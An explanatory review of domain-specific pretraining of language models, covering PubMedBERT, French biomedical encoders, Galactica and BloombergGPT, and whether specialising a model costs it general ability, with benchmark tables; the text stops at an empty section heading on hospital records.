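# Domain-Specific Pretraining and General Ability in Language Models

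## What it means to specialise a language model, and what could be lost

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. General-purpose models learn this from very large collections of text, mostly web pages, with some books, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. A domain-specific model is trained on an unusually large amount of text from one field, or domain, such as biomedicine, astronomy or finance. Developers build such models because clinical notes and company filings use words and conventions that are rare on the web, and because much of this text is private and was not in the general model's training data. Specialising a model may weaken its general ability, meaning its performance on tasks outside the domain, such as common knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics, code and following instructions.

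### How a language model learns

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "patient" is usually a single token, while a rare drug name may break into four or five. Developers measure training text in tokens, often billions of them.

Training starts with pretraining, which is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the true next token becomes more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define the loss on one prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

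loss = −log p(correct next token | text so far)

A model's loss is about 0.69 when it gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 when it gives it a probability of 0.05. The average loss over a text measures how badly the model predicts that text. Some models, such as BERT and its relatives, learn by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides. They do not write text, and developers use them mostly to classify it. Several early specialised models for biomedical and scientific text are of this kind.

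Held-out loss is a model's average loss on text it did not train on, and lower is better. A specialist needs at least two such figures, one for unseen text from its field and one for unseen general text. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports both for two small models, with one and three billion weights, that were trained further on 400 million tokens of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their loss on filings fell, while their loss on general text changed by no more than measurement noise. Jurafsky and Martin warn that loss figures are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and some specialists have their own token vocabulary.

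A newly pretrained model does little except continue text. An earlier draft of the textbook, by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), reprints an example from early work on GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this with fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training on examples of a task or on a small dataset. For a chat assistant, the examples are instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Developers then usually train the model further on people's preferences between alternative answers.

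Jurafsky and Martin use the term "base model" only for a model that has had pretraining and nothing more. In work on specialisation, the term needs a broader meaning. Here it refers to the model as it was before the specialisation under discussion, which may already follow instructions. The difference matters because an instruction-tuned model has more abilities that it could lose.

### Three routes to a specialist

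A developer can pretrain a new model from scratch on domain text alone. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) lists PubMedBERT, BioGPT and Galactica among the models pretrained this way on scientific text. Training from scratch allows a vocabulary built for the field, so specialist terms need not be split into fragments. However, it requires more than 100 billion tokens of raw domain text, according to *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a model for the energy sector, and few fields have that much.

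Pretraining from scratch on a mixture relaxes the requirement, since general text supplies most of what a model needs to learn about language. The mixture share is the fraction of training tokens that comes from the domain. It was about half for BloombergGPT, a financial model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, tested much smaller shares, between 0.1% and 5%, in runs of 200 billion tokens. Each domain dataset held only about 300 million tokens, so at 5% the training run went through the same domain text about 33 times.

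Continued pretraining trains a finished general model further on domain text, using the same next-token objective, as if that text had come at the end of the original training data. The model keeps its original vocabulary. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls this more practical than training from scratch when computing power is limited, and names the loss of general abilities as its main risk. Its use varies widely. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma and its drug-discovery model TxGemma had no continued pretraining on text, whereas the scientific model Intern-S1 had 5 trillion tokens.

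The line between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is blurred. Jurafsky and Martin treat continued pretraining as one kind of fine-tuning, and some experiments called fine-tuning train the model on raw documents, as pretraining does, but on fewer of them.

### What specialising can cost

Some of the loss comes from displacement, which needs no later stage of training to occur. If a developer can train a model on only 100 billion tokens and uses 30 billion for medicine, 70 billion remain for everything else. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, measured displacement using computer code as the domain. They trained small models with 374 million weights in two settings. In the "competitive" setting, every model received 132 billion tokens and code replaced ordinary language, making up as much as 90% of the total.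 In the "additive" setting, every model received the full 132 billion tokens of language, with code added on top.

More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a formal, code-like output. It worsened results on general knowledge, on understanding the implied meaning of a remark, and on turning active sentences into passive ones. Surprisingly, these declines also appeared in the additive setting, where code did not replace any language data. Petty and colleagues suspect that the proportion of language matters as well as the amount, because a model that sees relatively less of it forms weaker habits suited to language. Their models were tiny by current standards, and their mixtures were far more extreme than most specialists use. The effect can be hard to find when domain text makes up a small share of the data. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, runs with up to 5% domain text ended pretraining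 with about the same general loss as runs with none.

Displacement also occurs in continued pretraining, though less visibly. The computing power used for the domain stage could have gone to further general pretraining, and *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) treats dividing one compute budget between the two as an optimisation problem.

Overwriting happens only when a model is trained in stages. Training on medical text changes weights that also carry what the model learned earlier, and the training loss has no term that rewards keeping that earlier learning. Researchers call the resulting fall in earlier abilities forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures it in Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made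 by continuing the pretraining of its general models. The paper compares each specialist with the general model it started from and counts the questions that the general model answered correctly and the specialist got wrong. Forgetting was low to moderate across most subjects, larger for the mathematics models, and somewhat smaller in bigger models.

A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge, however. Harmon and colleagues found that a coder model, when asked who was president of the United States, may answer and then continue into code, often with further answers embedded in it, which makes the intended answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the problem. In this case the model still has the knowledge but has become less able to follow instructions or produce what it knows on request. Training on raw text is a plausible cause.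 *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of Portuguese well-drilling reports, points out that documents look quite unlike the conversations used in instruction tuning, and that training on them directly may interfere with what the model learned from those conversations.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) measured this in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four instruction-tuned models for one pass on raw text, either 3,226 biomedical documents or 5,000 invented news passages. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

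| Test | After pretraining only | After instruction and preference training | Then biomedical documents | Then news passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 24.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
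| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 38.3 |

The three skills that gained most from instruction and preference training also fell most after training on the news passages. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that training on documents moves a model back towards its state after pretraining. The correlation between what a skill had gained and what it later lost was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models, and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Each correlation covers only seven tests, though, and broad knowledge does not fit the pattern. Instruction training had added less than a point there, but the model lost about five, so a return to the pretrained state cannot explain the whole loss.

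Some models and training settings avoided this damage. Qwen3-8B kept its instruction following, mathematics and coding ability after training on the biomedical documents. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) kept the mathematics score at 50.5, but the score on biomedical questions then rose only from 70.2 to 73.1, compared with 77.4 under the original setting. Held-out loss on general text can miss this kind of damage because it measures how well a model continues a passage, which depends little on instruction following. Loss on domain text is an even worse guide. The blog post *Domain adapting LLMs* describes the standard workflow as collecting domain text, training on it, watching the loss go down and shipping the result, and warns that most practitioners notice its failures only when something downstream breaks.

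### Compared with which model?

Whether a specialised model has lost general ability depends on which model it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group takes a small general model that scores 57 out of 100 on a test of general ability. Its engineers continue the pretraining for 20 billion tokens, a quarter clinical and the rest general, and the resulting specialist scores 60. A twin trained from the same starting point on 20 billion general tokens also scores 60. A much larger general model that the hospital could rent scores 80.

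The same specialist model looks three points better than its base model, equal to its twin, and twenty points worse than the best general model available. The twin is a matched general model with the same size, training budget and recipe, but no extra domain text.

Comparing a specialist with its base model, as Harmon and colleagues did, shows whether the later training did damage. But this comparison can hide a loss caused by the domain text. Had the twin scored 64, the specialist would still have beaten its base model by three points, yet the clinical text would have lowered its score by four. Petty and colleagues object on these grounds to pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, since the code version has had more training and the comparison cannot control for the total amount. Only a matched general model isolates the effect of the domain text, which is why *The Finetuner's Fallacy* trained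 its runs with and without domain text on the same recipe and the same 200 billion tokens. Such twins are expensive to train, and most published specialists don't have one.

Comparing a specialised model with the best general model available helps a buyer decide which to install. But it is weak evidence about whether training on domain text does harm, because it mixes the effect of specialising with the effects of model size and training budget. The result also goes out of date whenever a better general model appears. *Can Continual Pretraining Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) takes up a version of this comparison for medicine.

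The loss would affect ordinary work in a hospital, bank or laboratory. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) gives the examples of a financial assistant that has to follow an unfamiliar instruction and a medical answer that requires reading comprehension. A test of financial or medical knowledge may not measure either ability. A laboratory may want the model to write analysis code as well as recall the literature. Some buyers also have fewer general models available to them. If patient records must not leave the building, the hospital's alternative to the specialist is the best general model it can run on its own machines, and the twenty-point gap in the example may shrink to very little.

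## Training from scratch on domain text alone

A model pretrained only on domain text is trained on almost no general text, so testing it should show clearly what a model loses by specializing. But most researchers who trained such models wanted to know whether they did better within the domain, and few tested anything else. They worked mainly with encoders, which are BERT-type models trained to predict hidden words. An encoder turns a passage into numbers that represent it. Developers then add a small output layer and fine-tune the model on a task, such as marking every drug name in an abstract.

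### PubMedBERT and the vocabulary argument

BioBERT established the usual way to build biomedical encoders. Its developers took BERT, which Google had trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and continued the pretraining on 4.5 billion words from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021) doubted that pretraining on general text first helped. They trained PubMedBERT, a model of the same size with about 100 million weights, from scratch on 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words). Training took about five days on one machine with 16 graphics processors (GPUs).

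Gu and colleagues reasoned that most general text differs so much from biomedical text that learning it first could do harm, and that later training may not fully undo a poor starting point. They also objected to BERT's vocabulary. Before training, an algorithm builds the vocabulary by splitting the words in a corpus into characters and repeatedly joining fragments that often occur together, until it reaches a fixed size, typically 30,000 tokens. BERT's vocabulary was built from Wikipedia and books, so it lacks many medical words. BERT splits "naloxone" into na-lo-xon-e and "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces, while PubMedBERT has a single token for each. BioBERT inherited BERT's vocabulary, so it must use some of its capacity to learn what these fragments mean in combination. The PubMed vocabulary also shortens the input, and passages in one drug-interaction dataset average 76 tokens with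 it and 106 with BERT's.

Gu and colleagues compared the models on BLURB, a benchmark they assembled from 13 biomedical datasets. It covers six types of task, including finding names of diseases and genes, extracting relations between them, and answering yes-or-no questions. The BLURB score averages the scores for the six types.

| Model | Pretraining | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | From scratch on PubMed abstracts | 81.16 |
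| BioBERT | BERT, continued on PubMed | 80.34 |
| SciBERT | From scratch on biomedical and computer science papers | 78.86 |
| ClinicalBERT | BioBERT, continued on hospital notes | 77.29 |
| RoBERTa | General web text | 76.46 |
| BlueBERT | BERT, continued on PubMed and hospital notes | 76.27 |
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 76.11 |

Biomedical text clearly helped, but the evidence for training from scratch is weaker. PubMedBERT scored 0.82 points higher than BioBERT overall, and more than half of that lead comes from one sentence-similarity task with only 20 sentence pairs in its test set. BioBERT did better on one of the disease-name datasets and on PubMedQA, a set of research questions.

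Another experiment by Gu and colleagues weakens the vocabulary argument. They gave a model the PubMed vocabulary but trained it on general text and then on PubMed. It scored 80.03, slightly below BioBERT, whose vocabulary splits biomedical words into fragments. The gap between this model and PubMedBERT comes mostly from BioASQ, a question-answering dataset with 140 test questions, where the difference is about twelve answers.

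*Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) compared a replica of PubMedBERT with a model pretrained using a vocabulary that splits biomedical terms where human experts would. The two models performed almost equally on every dataset, which suggests that awkward splits matter less than they appear to. Because both vocabularies were biomedical, the experiment does not show that a general vocabulary is harmless.

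Gu and colleagues stopped one PubMed-only run after half the usual computation, about as much as BioBERT's developers used to train the existing BERT model further on PubMed. That run scored 80.23, against 80.34 for BioBERT. The two approaches therefore performed about equally well for the same amount of new computation, and the from-scratch model scored higher only with twice as much training.

### The French dispute

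French researchers soon reached opposite conclusions about whether to train from scratch or continue pretraining a general model. For *DrBERT*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2023) collected 1.1 billion words of medical French from 24 websites and trained an encoder on them from scratch, with its own vocabulary. They also continued pretraining CamemBERT, the leading general French encoder, on medical text, and found that the from-scratch model did better.

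Touchent, Romary and de La Clergerie (2023), in *CamemBERT-bio*, disagreed. They continued training CamemBERT on 413 million words, using two GPUs for 39 hours. DrBERT had taken 128 GPUs of the same type for 20 hours, about 33 times as many GPU-hours. CamemBERT-bio beat CamemBERT by an average of 2.54 points on five tests of finding medical names in text. The tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. CamemBERT-bio improved even though it kept CamemBERT's vocabulary, which fits medical text poorly. A specialised vocabulary that Touchent and colleagues built for comparison shared only 45% of its entries with CamemBERT's.

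Part of the disagreement was about scoring. Labrak and colleagues had graded every token separately, including the many tokens that are not part of a medical name. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model's vocabulary, so two models could be graded on different numbers of predictions for the same sentence. Touchent and colleagues graded whole names instead, which removes that dependence.

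Bazoge, Morin and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on DrBERT, noted the contradiction in *Adaptation of Biomedical and Clinical Pretrained Models to French Long Documents* and re-examined the question for models that accept documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Across 16 tasks, they found that continuing to train an English clinical model on French text could outperform training a French model from scratch, so clinical pretraining was useful even in another language.

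Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tested both models from the original dispute on eight French biomedical tasks. CamemBERT-bio won the two named-entity recognition tasks and averaged 38.3 overall, while DrBERT won the other six and averaged 50.1. ModernCamemBERT, a recent general model with no biomedical sources in its pretraining data, beat both with an average of 56.7. It accepts 8,192 tokens, while the older models stop at 512 and cut off long clinical documents. Continuing to train ModernCamemBERT on 10 billion tokens of medical text raised its average to 58.9. The average reached 61.6 when Touchent and de la Clergerie trained the model to predict the next token for most of that training, then switched back to predicting masked words.

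The English results were closer. PubMedBERT averaged 77.0 over 11 tasks, against 78.0 for a general model of similar size that was trained further on 50 billion tokens of medical text. PubMedBERT had the best score on three tasks with short texts but fell well behind on long hospital documents. The models in these comparisons also differ in age and design, so the results cannot isolate the effect of training from scratch. They do show that a model's design and the length of text it accepts can matter more than whether it was trained from scratch.

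### Did anyone test these encoders outside their field?

None of the studies described so far tested a model on general tasks. All 13 BLURB datasets are biomedical, and so are the French tests. The results therefore don't show how well PubMedBERT would classify film reviews or news stories.

Some evidence suggests that such a loss could occur even between two kinds of medical text. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT trained further on hospital notes, scored three points lower than BioBERT on BLURB, whose tasks come from research abstracts. Touchent and colleagues describe a similar limit in an earlier project that continued training CamemBERT on 21 million documents from Paris hospitals. The resulting model improved by 3% on the hospitals' own test data but did not improve on drug leaflets or the titles of scientific articles.

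Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, pretrained encoders on seven collections of text: film reviews, tweets, two sets of online comments, news, short questions and medical abstracts. For each collection, they trained one BERT-type model from scratch and continued the pretraining of another that had started on BERT's general corpus. They then tested every model, without fine-tuning it, on nine classification tasks drawn from all seven collections. In the main test, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, using between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, and compared the results with those for ordinary BERT.

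When the pretraining text matched the task, small models trained from scratch usually performed about as well as BERT, even though BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words and the largest of the seven collections held 100 million. The medical collection held only 1.8 million. The exception was the model trained on the collection of short questions, which had 56,000 words. Continuing BERT's pretraining on the matching text gave the largest improvements.

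Where the text did not match the task, the outcomes were mixed, with some models better than BERT and others worse. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni suspected that similarity between the two texts explained the difference. One of their measures of similarity is the share of the task's words and short phrases that also occur in the pretraining text:

coverage = (distinct phrases found in both texts) / (distinct phrases in the task's text)

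For the models that continued training from BERT, the rank correlation between coverage and improvement on the main test was 0.74 across all tasks. Specialized models therefore tended to stay as useful or improve on text that resembled their training data, and to become less useful on other text. All nine tasks involve classifying short texts by topic, sentiment or toxicity, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning, broad knowledge or following instructions.

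### Generative models

Losing general ability matters more for a model that generates text, which can be asked to do almost anything, than for an encoder, which has few general abilities to lose. The early biomedical generators, BioGPT and BioMedLM, followed the same approach as PubMedBERT. Both are GPT-style models trained from scratch on PubMed text, with up to 1.5 billion parameters for BioGPT and 2.7 billion for BioMedLM.

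In *How Important is Domain Specificity in Language Models and Instruction Finetuning*, Brokman and Kavuluru (2024) note that two biomedical models had beaten general models of similar size on biomedical tasks in earlier tests. They compared biomedical and general generative models on four biomedical datasets for relation extraction, which includes tasks such as finding which drugs interact. The general models typically did better. This result comes mostly from models that are not GPT-type, because the GPT-type models, both biomedical and general, performed too poorly to compare, except for BioGPT on one dataset.

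### Galactica

Galactica is the most important case because Meta trained it at large scale almost entirely on scientific material and then tested it on general tasks. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked whether a small, carefully chosen corpus could replace the huge web collections behind other large models. Their corpus contained 106 billion tokens, with 83% from papers and abstracts, 6.9% from academic code, and 6.5% from reference works such as Wikipedia and textbooks. Most of the rest came from scientific databases and a heavily filtered slice of the web. They built the vocabulary from this corpus, with special markers for citations, protein sequences, chemical formulas and step-by-step working.

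The five versions ranged from 125 million to 120 billion weights. Each trained on 450 billion tokens, a little more than four passes over the corpus. Loss on held-out text kept falling through all four passes, although earlier research had suggested that repeating training text harms a model. The largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, when its held-out loss rose, and Taylor and colleagues ended the training there.

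Galactica's scientific results were strong for 2022. When given the names of well-known equations and asked to write them out, the 120-billion-parameter model got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, while Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 8.8%. Galactica also set records on two sets of medical questions, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, although its corpus included the training portions of both.

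Taylor and colleagues then tested Galactica on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection of varied tests. Most of the tasks are unrelated to science and cover subjects like metaphors, proverbs, irony and film recommendations. Galactica scored 48.7% with 120 billion weights and 46.6% with 30 billion. Two general models with about 175 billion weights each scored lower. OPT, also from Meta, scored 43.4%, and BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, scored 42.6%. The results surprised Taylor and colleagues, who had expected Galactica to lose some generality in exchange for scientific skill.

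"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" attributes the model's better results than OPT and BLOOM on general tasks to its carefully selected corpus, which is mostly academic prose. The paper argues that earlier open models put too much effort into scale and too little into filtering. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because Galactica has no matched general model and differs from OPT and BLOOM in its vocabulary, amount of training, repetition of the data and much else.

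The margin also shrinks when every task counts equally. The 30-billion-parameter version then leads OPT by only 0.1 points, 42.7% to 42.6%, and the larger version leads by 2.7 points. The larger version beats OPT on 34 of the 57 tasks. Some of its biggest leads are on physics, physical intuition and questions about human organs, which are close to its training data. It does clearly worse than OPT on riddles, film recommendations and reasoning about fantasy worlds, and slightly worse on general knowledge.

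OPT and BLOOM were weak baselines, too. Taylor and colleagues also report results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in school, university and professional subjects. The table averages the 37 subjects outside their main scientific comparison, mostly history, law, politics, business and social science, with a few in medicine. It adds Gopher and Chinchilla, two stronger general models from DeepMind that they left out of the BIG-bench comparison.

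| Model | Weights (billions) | 57 BIG-bench tasks (%) | 37 other MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 | 43.4 | 29 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 42.6 | 30 |
| Galactica | 30 | 46.6 | 52 |
| Galactica | 120 | 48.7 | 58 |
| Gopher | 280 | not reported | 68 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | not reported | 76 |

Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. OPT and BLOOM barely exceed that, and both score zero on jurisprudence, which suggests a fault in how the test handled their answers. Chinchilla leads the larger Galactica by 18 points, despite having fewer weights. The gap is 25 points on US history and 23 on world religions. Some of the difference may come from the test format, since the other models' prompts included five worked examples before each question and Galactica's included none.

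A more direct explanation is the makeup of the training corpus. Taylor and colleagues excluded papers in history, political science, economics, philosophy, sociology and several other fields from the Semantic Scholar collection, one of their three largest sources of papers, citing concerns about quality. Galactica was weak in these subjects, and its developers advise against using it for tasks that need broad knowledge of society.

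Galactica was also not a pure test of training on scientific text. Its corpus contained about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which is more general reference text than BERT had in its entire training. It also contained 358 million tokens of prompts, which are tasks written as questions with answers. Many were about chemistry, but others came from school reading exams, common-sense quizzes and conversations about Wikipedia articles. Taylor and colleagues did not use the BIG-bench prompt format in training, but they did train Galactica on related skills. On BIG-bench's reading-comprehension questions, which come from a graduate admissions exam, Galactica scored 35.5% and OPT scored 12.9%.

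Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scientific corpus, and that more work is needed to find out whether scientific text alone can produce general language ability. Galactica shows that a model can acquire respectable general skills from a corpus that is more than four-fifths research papers, but not that the rest of the corpus was unnecessary. The comparison with Chinchilla also suggests that training on such a narrow corpus weakened the model's general knowledge.

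Leaving out ordinary web text also reduced stereotyping. In a test that pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, an unbiased model would prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica preferred it in 60.5% of pairs and OPT in 69.5%. Taylor and colleagues point out that OPT had trained heavily on Reddit text.

### Cost, and why the route became rare

PubMed can supply the few billion words that a biomedical encoder needs, but large generative models need far more. According to Taylor and colleagues, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, about thirteen times the size of the Galactica corpus, which already drew on 48 million papers and abstracts. Galactica's developers trained on their text repeatedly, until the largest model began to overfit. They could have added papers behind paywalls, but developers in most other fields would run out of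 text much sooner.

The general models that a specialist model must beat have meanwhile improved, and many were already trained on the specialist's text. Touchent and de la Clergerie found that their training method helped less in English than in French. They attribute this to the English base model's pretraining, which included scientific literature, whereas the French one had trained on general web pages. A developer who starts from scratch has to teach a new model the language, common knowledge and much of the domain knowledge that a general model trained on the domain's text has already learned.

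Adapting a general model could also produce better results in the specialist model's own domain. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on text with mathematical notation, and it scored 33.6% on MATH, against Galactica's 20.4%. Minerva has more than four times as many weights, so this is not a fair test of the two approaches, but it shows what a developer who already had a large general model could do.

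Developers continued for a time to train large specialist models from scratch, but they stopped relying on domain text alone. BloombergGPT, which followed Galactica in 2023, was trained on a mixture of financial and general text.

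## Training from scratch on private and public text together

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, from scratch on roughly equal parts financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the mixture. First, Bloomberg uses language software for many kinds of task, which suits a general model, but most of those tasks concern finance. Second, Galactica had done well on general tests after training on a largely scientific corpus, and Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could gain skill in one field without losing general performance. They concluded that it could, and the paper describes the corpus and training run in enough detail to check that conclusion.

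### What the corpus contained

The corpus held 709 billion tokens. Training covered 569 billion of them, or about 80%.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from financially relevant sites | 298 | 42.0 |
| News from other publishers | 38 | 5.3 |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.0 |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2 |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 | 0.7 |
| **All financial text** | **363** | **51.3** |
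| The Pile (web pages, books, code, papers, court opinions) | 184 | 25.9 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 138 | 19.5 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 3.4 |
| **All public general text** | **345** | **48.7** |

Financial text makes up 51% of BloombergGPT's training corpus, but most of it is public. Crawled web pages alone account for 42% of the corpus. Bloomberg chose sites with financially relevant content, but it classified the pages mainly by the location of the site, and the documents vary as widely as those in any web crawl. Filings and press releases are also public, although most filings are long PDFs that general web collections leave out. Licensed news and Bloomberg's own writing together make up about 6% of the corpus. BloombergGPT is therefore good evidence about training on web text that leans towards finance, but weaker evidence about training on large amounts of confidential text.

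Wu and colleagues chose the even split by preference rather than by experiment. They had a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours, for which the scaling rules from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggested a model of about 50 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Bloomberg had about 700 billion tokens. It could easily have added general text, but it had no more financial text, and the team did not want the financial share to fall below half. Adding enough general text to reach 1.1 trillion tokens would have cut that share to about a third.

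In the first attempt, the team sorted the financial documents by month so that the model would train on the newest facts last. Progress stalled after about a week, and the team switched to shuffled data, though it could not establish whether the ordering had caused the stall. The successful run took about 53 days on 512 GPUs, and the team ended it when the held-out loss stopped improving.

### Results on financial tasks

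Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models they could run themselves: OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, an open model trained on the Pile. They added published GPT-3 scores where these existed. The table gives average scores in percent. The financial columns use F1 for most tasks and accuracy for one.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Public financial tasks | Bloomberg's sentiment tasks | BIG-bench Hard | MMLU | Reading comprehension |
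|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 51 | 569 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 472 | 51.9 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| OPT | 66 | 300 | 53.0 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 50.2 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 366 | 54.4 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 49.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 43.9 | 67.0 |

BloombergGPT came first on four of the five public financial tasks and a close second on the other. Its average lead over BLOOM was eight points, but more than half came from one task with only 235 test sentences, which involved judging the sentiment of financial headlines and short posts. It led BLOOM by about seven points on questions about earnings reports, where the model has to do arithmetic on figures in tables, and by less than one point on sentences from financial news.

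BloombergGPT's large lead on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tasks probably overstates its advantage in financial knowledge. Each model had to label a text as positive, negative or neutral for a company or country after seeing five worked examples, with no description of the task. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the others between 14 and 21, while picking labels at random would score about 33. Scores that far below chance suggest that the general models misapplied the labels, which they could do even while understanding the news. On social media posts, where the general models handled the format, BloombergGPT led by only one to six points. Wu and colleagues also note that BloombergGPT had probably trained on unlabelled copies of some of the test documents.

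Two other internal tests separate financial knowledge from language skill more clearly. In the first, models had to find the names of companies, people and places in Bloomberg's documents, and BLOOM scored 64.8 to BloombergGPT's 62.6. In the second, they had to give the stock ticker of each company mentioned, such as INTC for Intel, which requires financial knowledge. BloombergGPT scored 64.8, OPT 58.8 and BLOOM 45.4.

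Held-out loss supports the same conclusion. BloombergGPT had the lowest loss on every type of financial document dated later than anything in the training data, with its widest lead on filings. The team reported this comparison only for financial text, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts general text.

### Did the mixture cost general ability?

Wu and colleagues state that specialising the model did not reduce its general ability. The scores support a narrower claim, that BloombergGPT matched or beat general models of similar size available to Bloomberg in early 2023. It beat OPT and GPT-NeoX on the average of every group of general tests. BLOOM, which has more than three times as many weights, tied with BloombergGPT on MMLU and beat it on BIG-bench Hard. BLOOM's advantage on BIG-bench Hard came almost entirely from algorithmic puzzles such as matching brackets.

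Part of the reason is that BloombergGPT trained on at least as much general text as its closest rival, OPT. About 277 billion of BloombergGPT's 569 billion training tokens were general, against 300 billion for OPT, but these counts are not directly comparable. BloombergGPT's vocabulary has 131,072 entries, some of which span several words, while a typical vocabulary has about 50,000, so BloombergGPT needs fewer tokens for the same passage. By the team's own count, the public half of the corpus comes to 345 billion tokens in BloombergGPT's vocabulary and 434 billion in OPT's. At that ratio, BloombergGPT's general text comes to roughly 350 billion of OPT's tokens, which is more than OPT trained on, and OPT repeated some of its data. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, but only about one-third were English.

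The financial text was thus added to what was then a full training set of general text. The comparison with OPT resembles the "additive" setting in the code experiments by Petty and colleagues, where code is added without removing other text. It doesn't show how a model of 50 billion weights with the same vocabulary and design would have scored after 569 billion tokens of general text. Bloomberg never trained that model, which would have required a second run of about the same length.

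The comparison with GPT-NeoX gives some reason to suspect that training on financial text reduced BloombergGPT's general ability. GPT-NeoX used about a third of BloombergGPT's computation and had fewer than half as many weights, yet it scored only 1.7 points lower on BIG-bench Hard and 3.2 points lower on MMLU. A model trained only on general text with as much computation as BloombergGPT might have beaten GPT-NeoX by more. However, all five models did poorly on these tests, so the differences between them are weak evidence. None scored above 44% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%.

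Some of BloombergGPT's good general results may also have little to do with mixing private and public text. It led OPT by an average of 11 points across six reading comprehension tests, but most of that lead comes from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and MultiRC, which asks questions that draw on several sentences. OPT scored 18.8% on MultiRC, while GPT-3 scored 72.9%. On the other four tests, BloombergGPT averaged 57.6 and OPT 56.2. Wu and colleagues attribute their results first to the carefully prepared data, then to the vocabulary, then to the model's design, but they ran no experiment that separates the three, and a general model could have had the same vocabulary and design.

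GPT-3 outperformed BloombergGPT on MMLU, reading comprehension and a group of grammar and inference tests. On MMLU, it led by ten points in the social sciences. Despite having no special training in finance, it also led by 2.4 points in the miscellaneous group, which includes finance and accounting questions.

Bloomberg's comparison did not include some stronger general models. Chinchilla scored far higher on MMLU than BloombergGPT, but DeepMind had not released it, so Bloomberg could not run it. Bloomberg also left out LLaMA, a general model of comparable size from Meta, because it appeared while the team was writing the paper and they had not received the weights. These omissions matter little to whether financial text harmed general ability, since Chinchilla trained on far more text than BloombergGPT. But they mean that "no sacrifice" is only relative to a few weaker models. How BloombergGPT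 compares with GPT-4 on financial work is a separate question.

### Hospital records and public text

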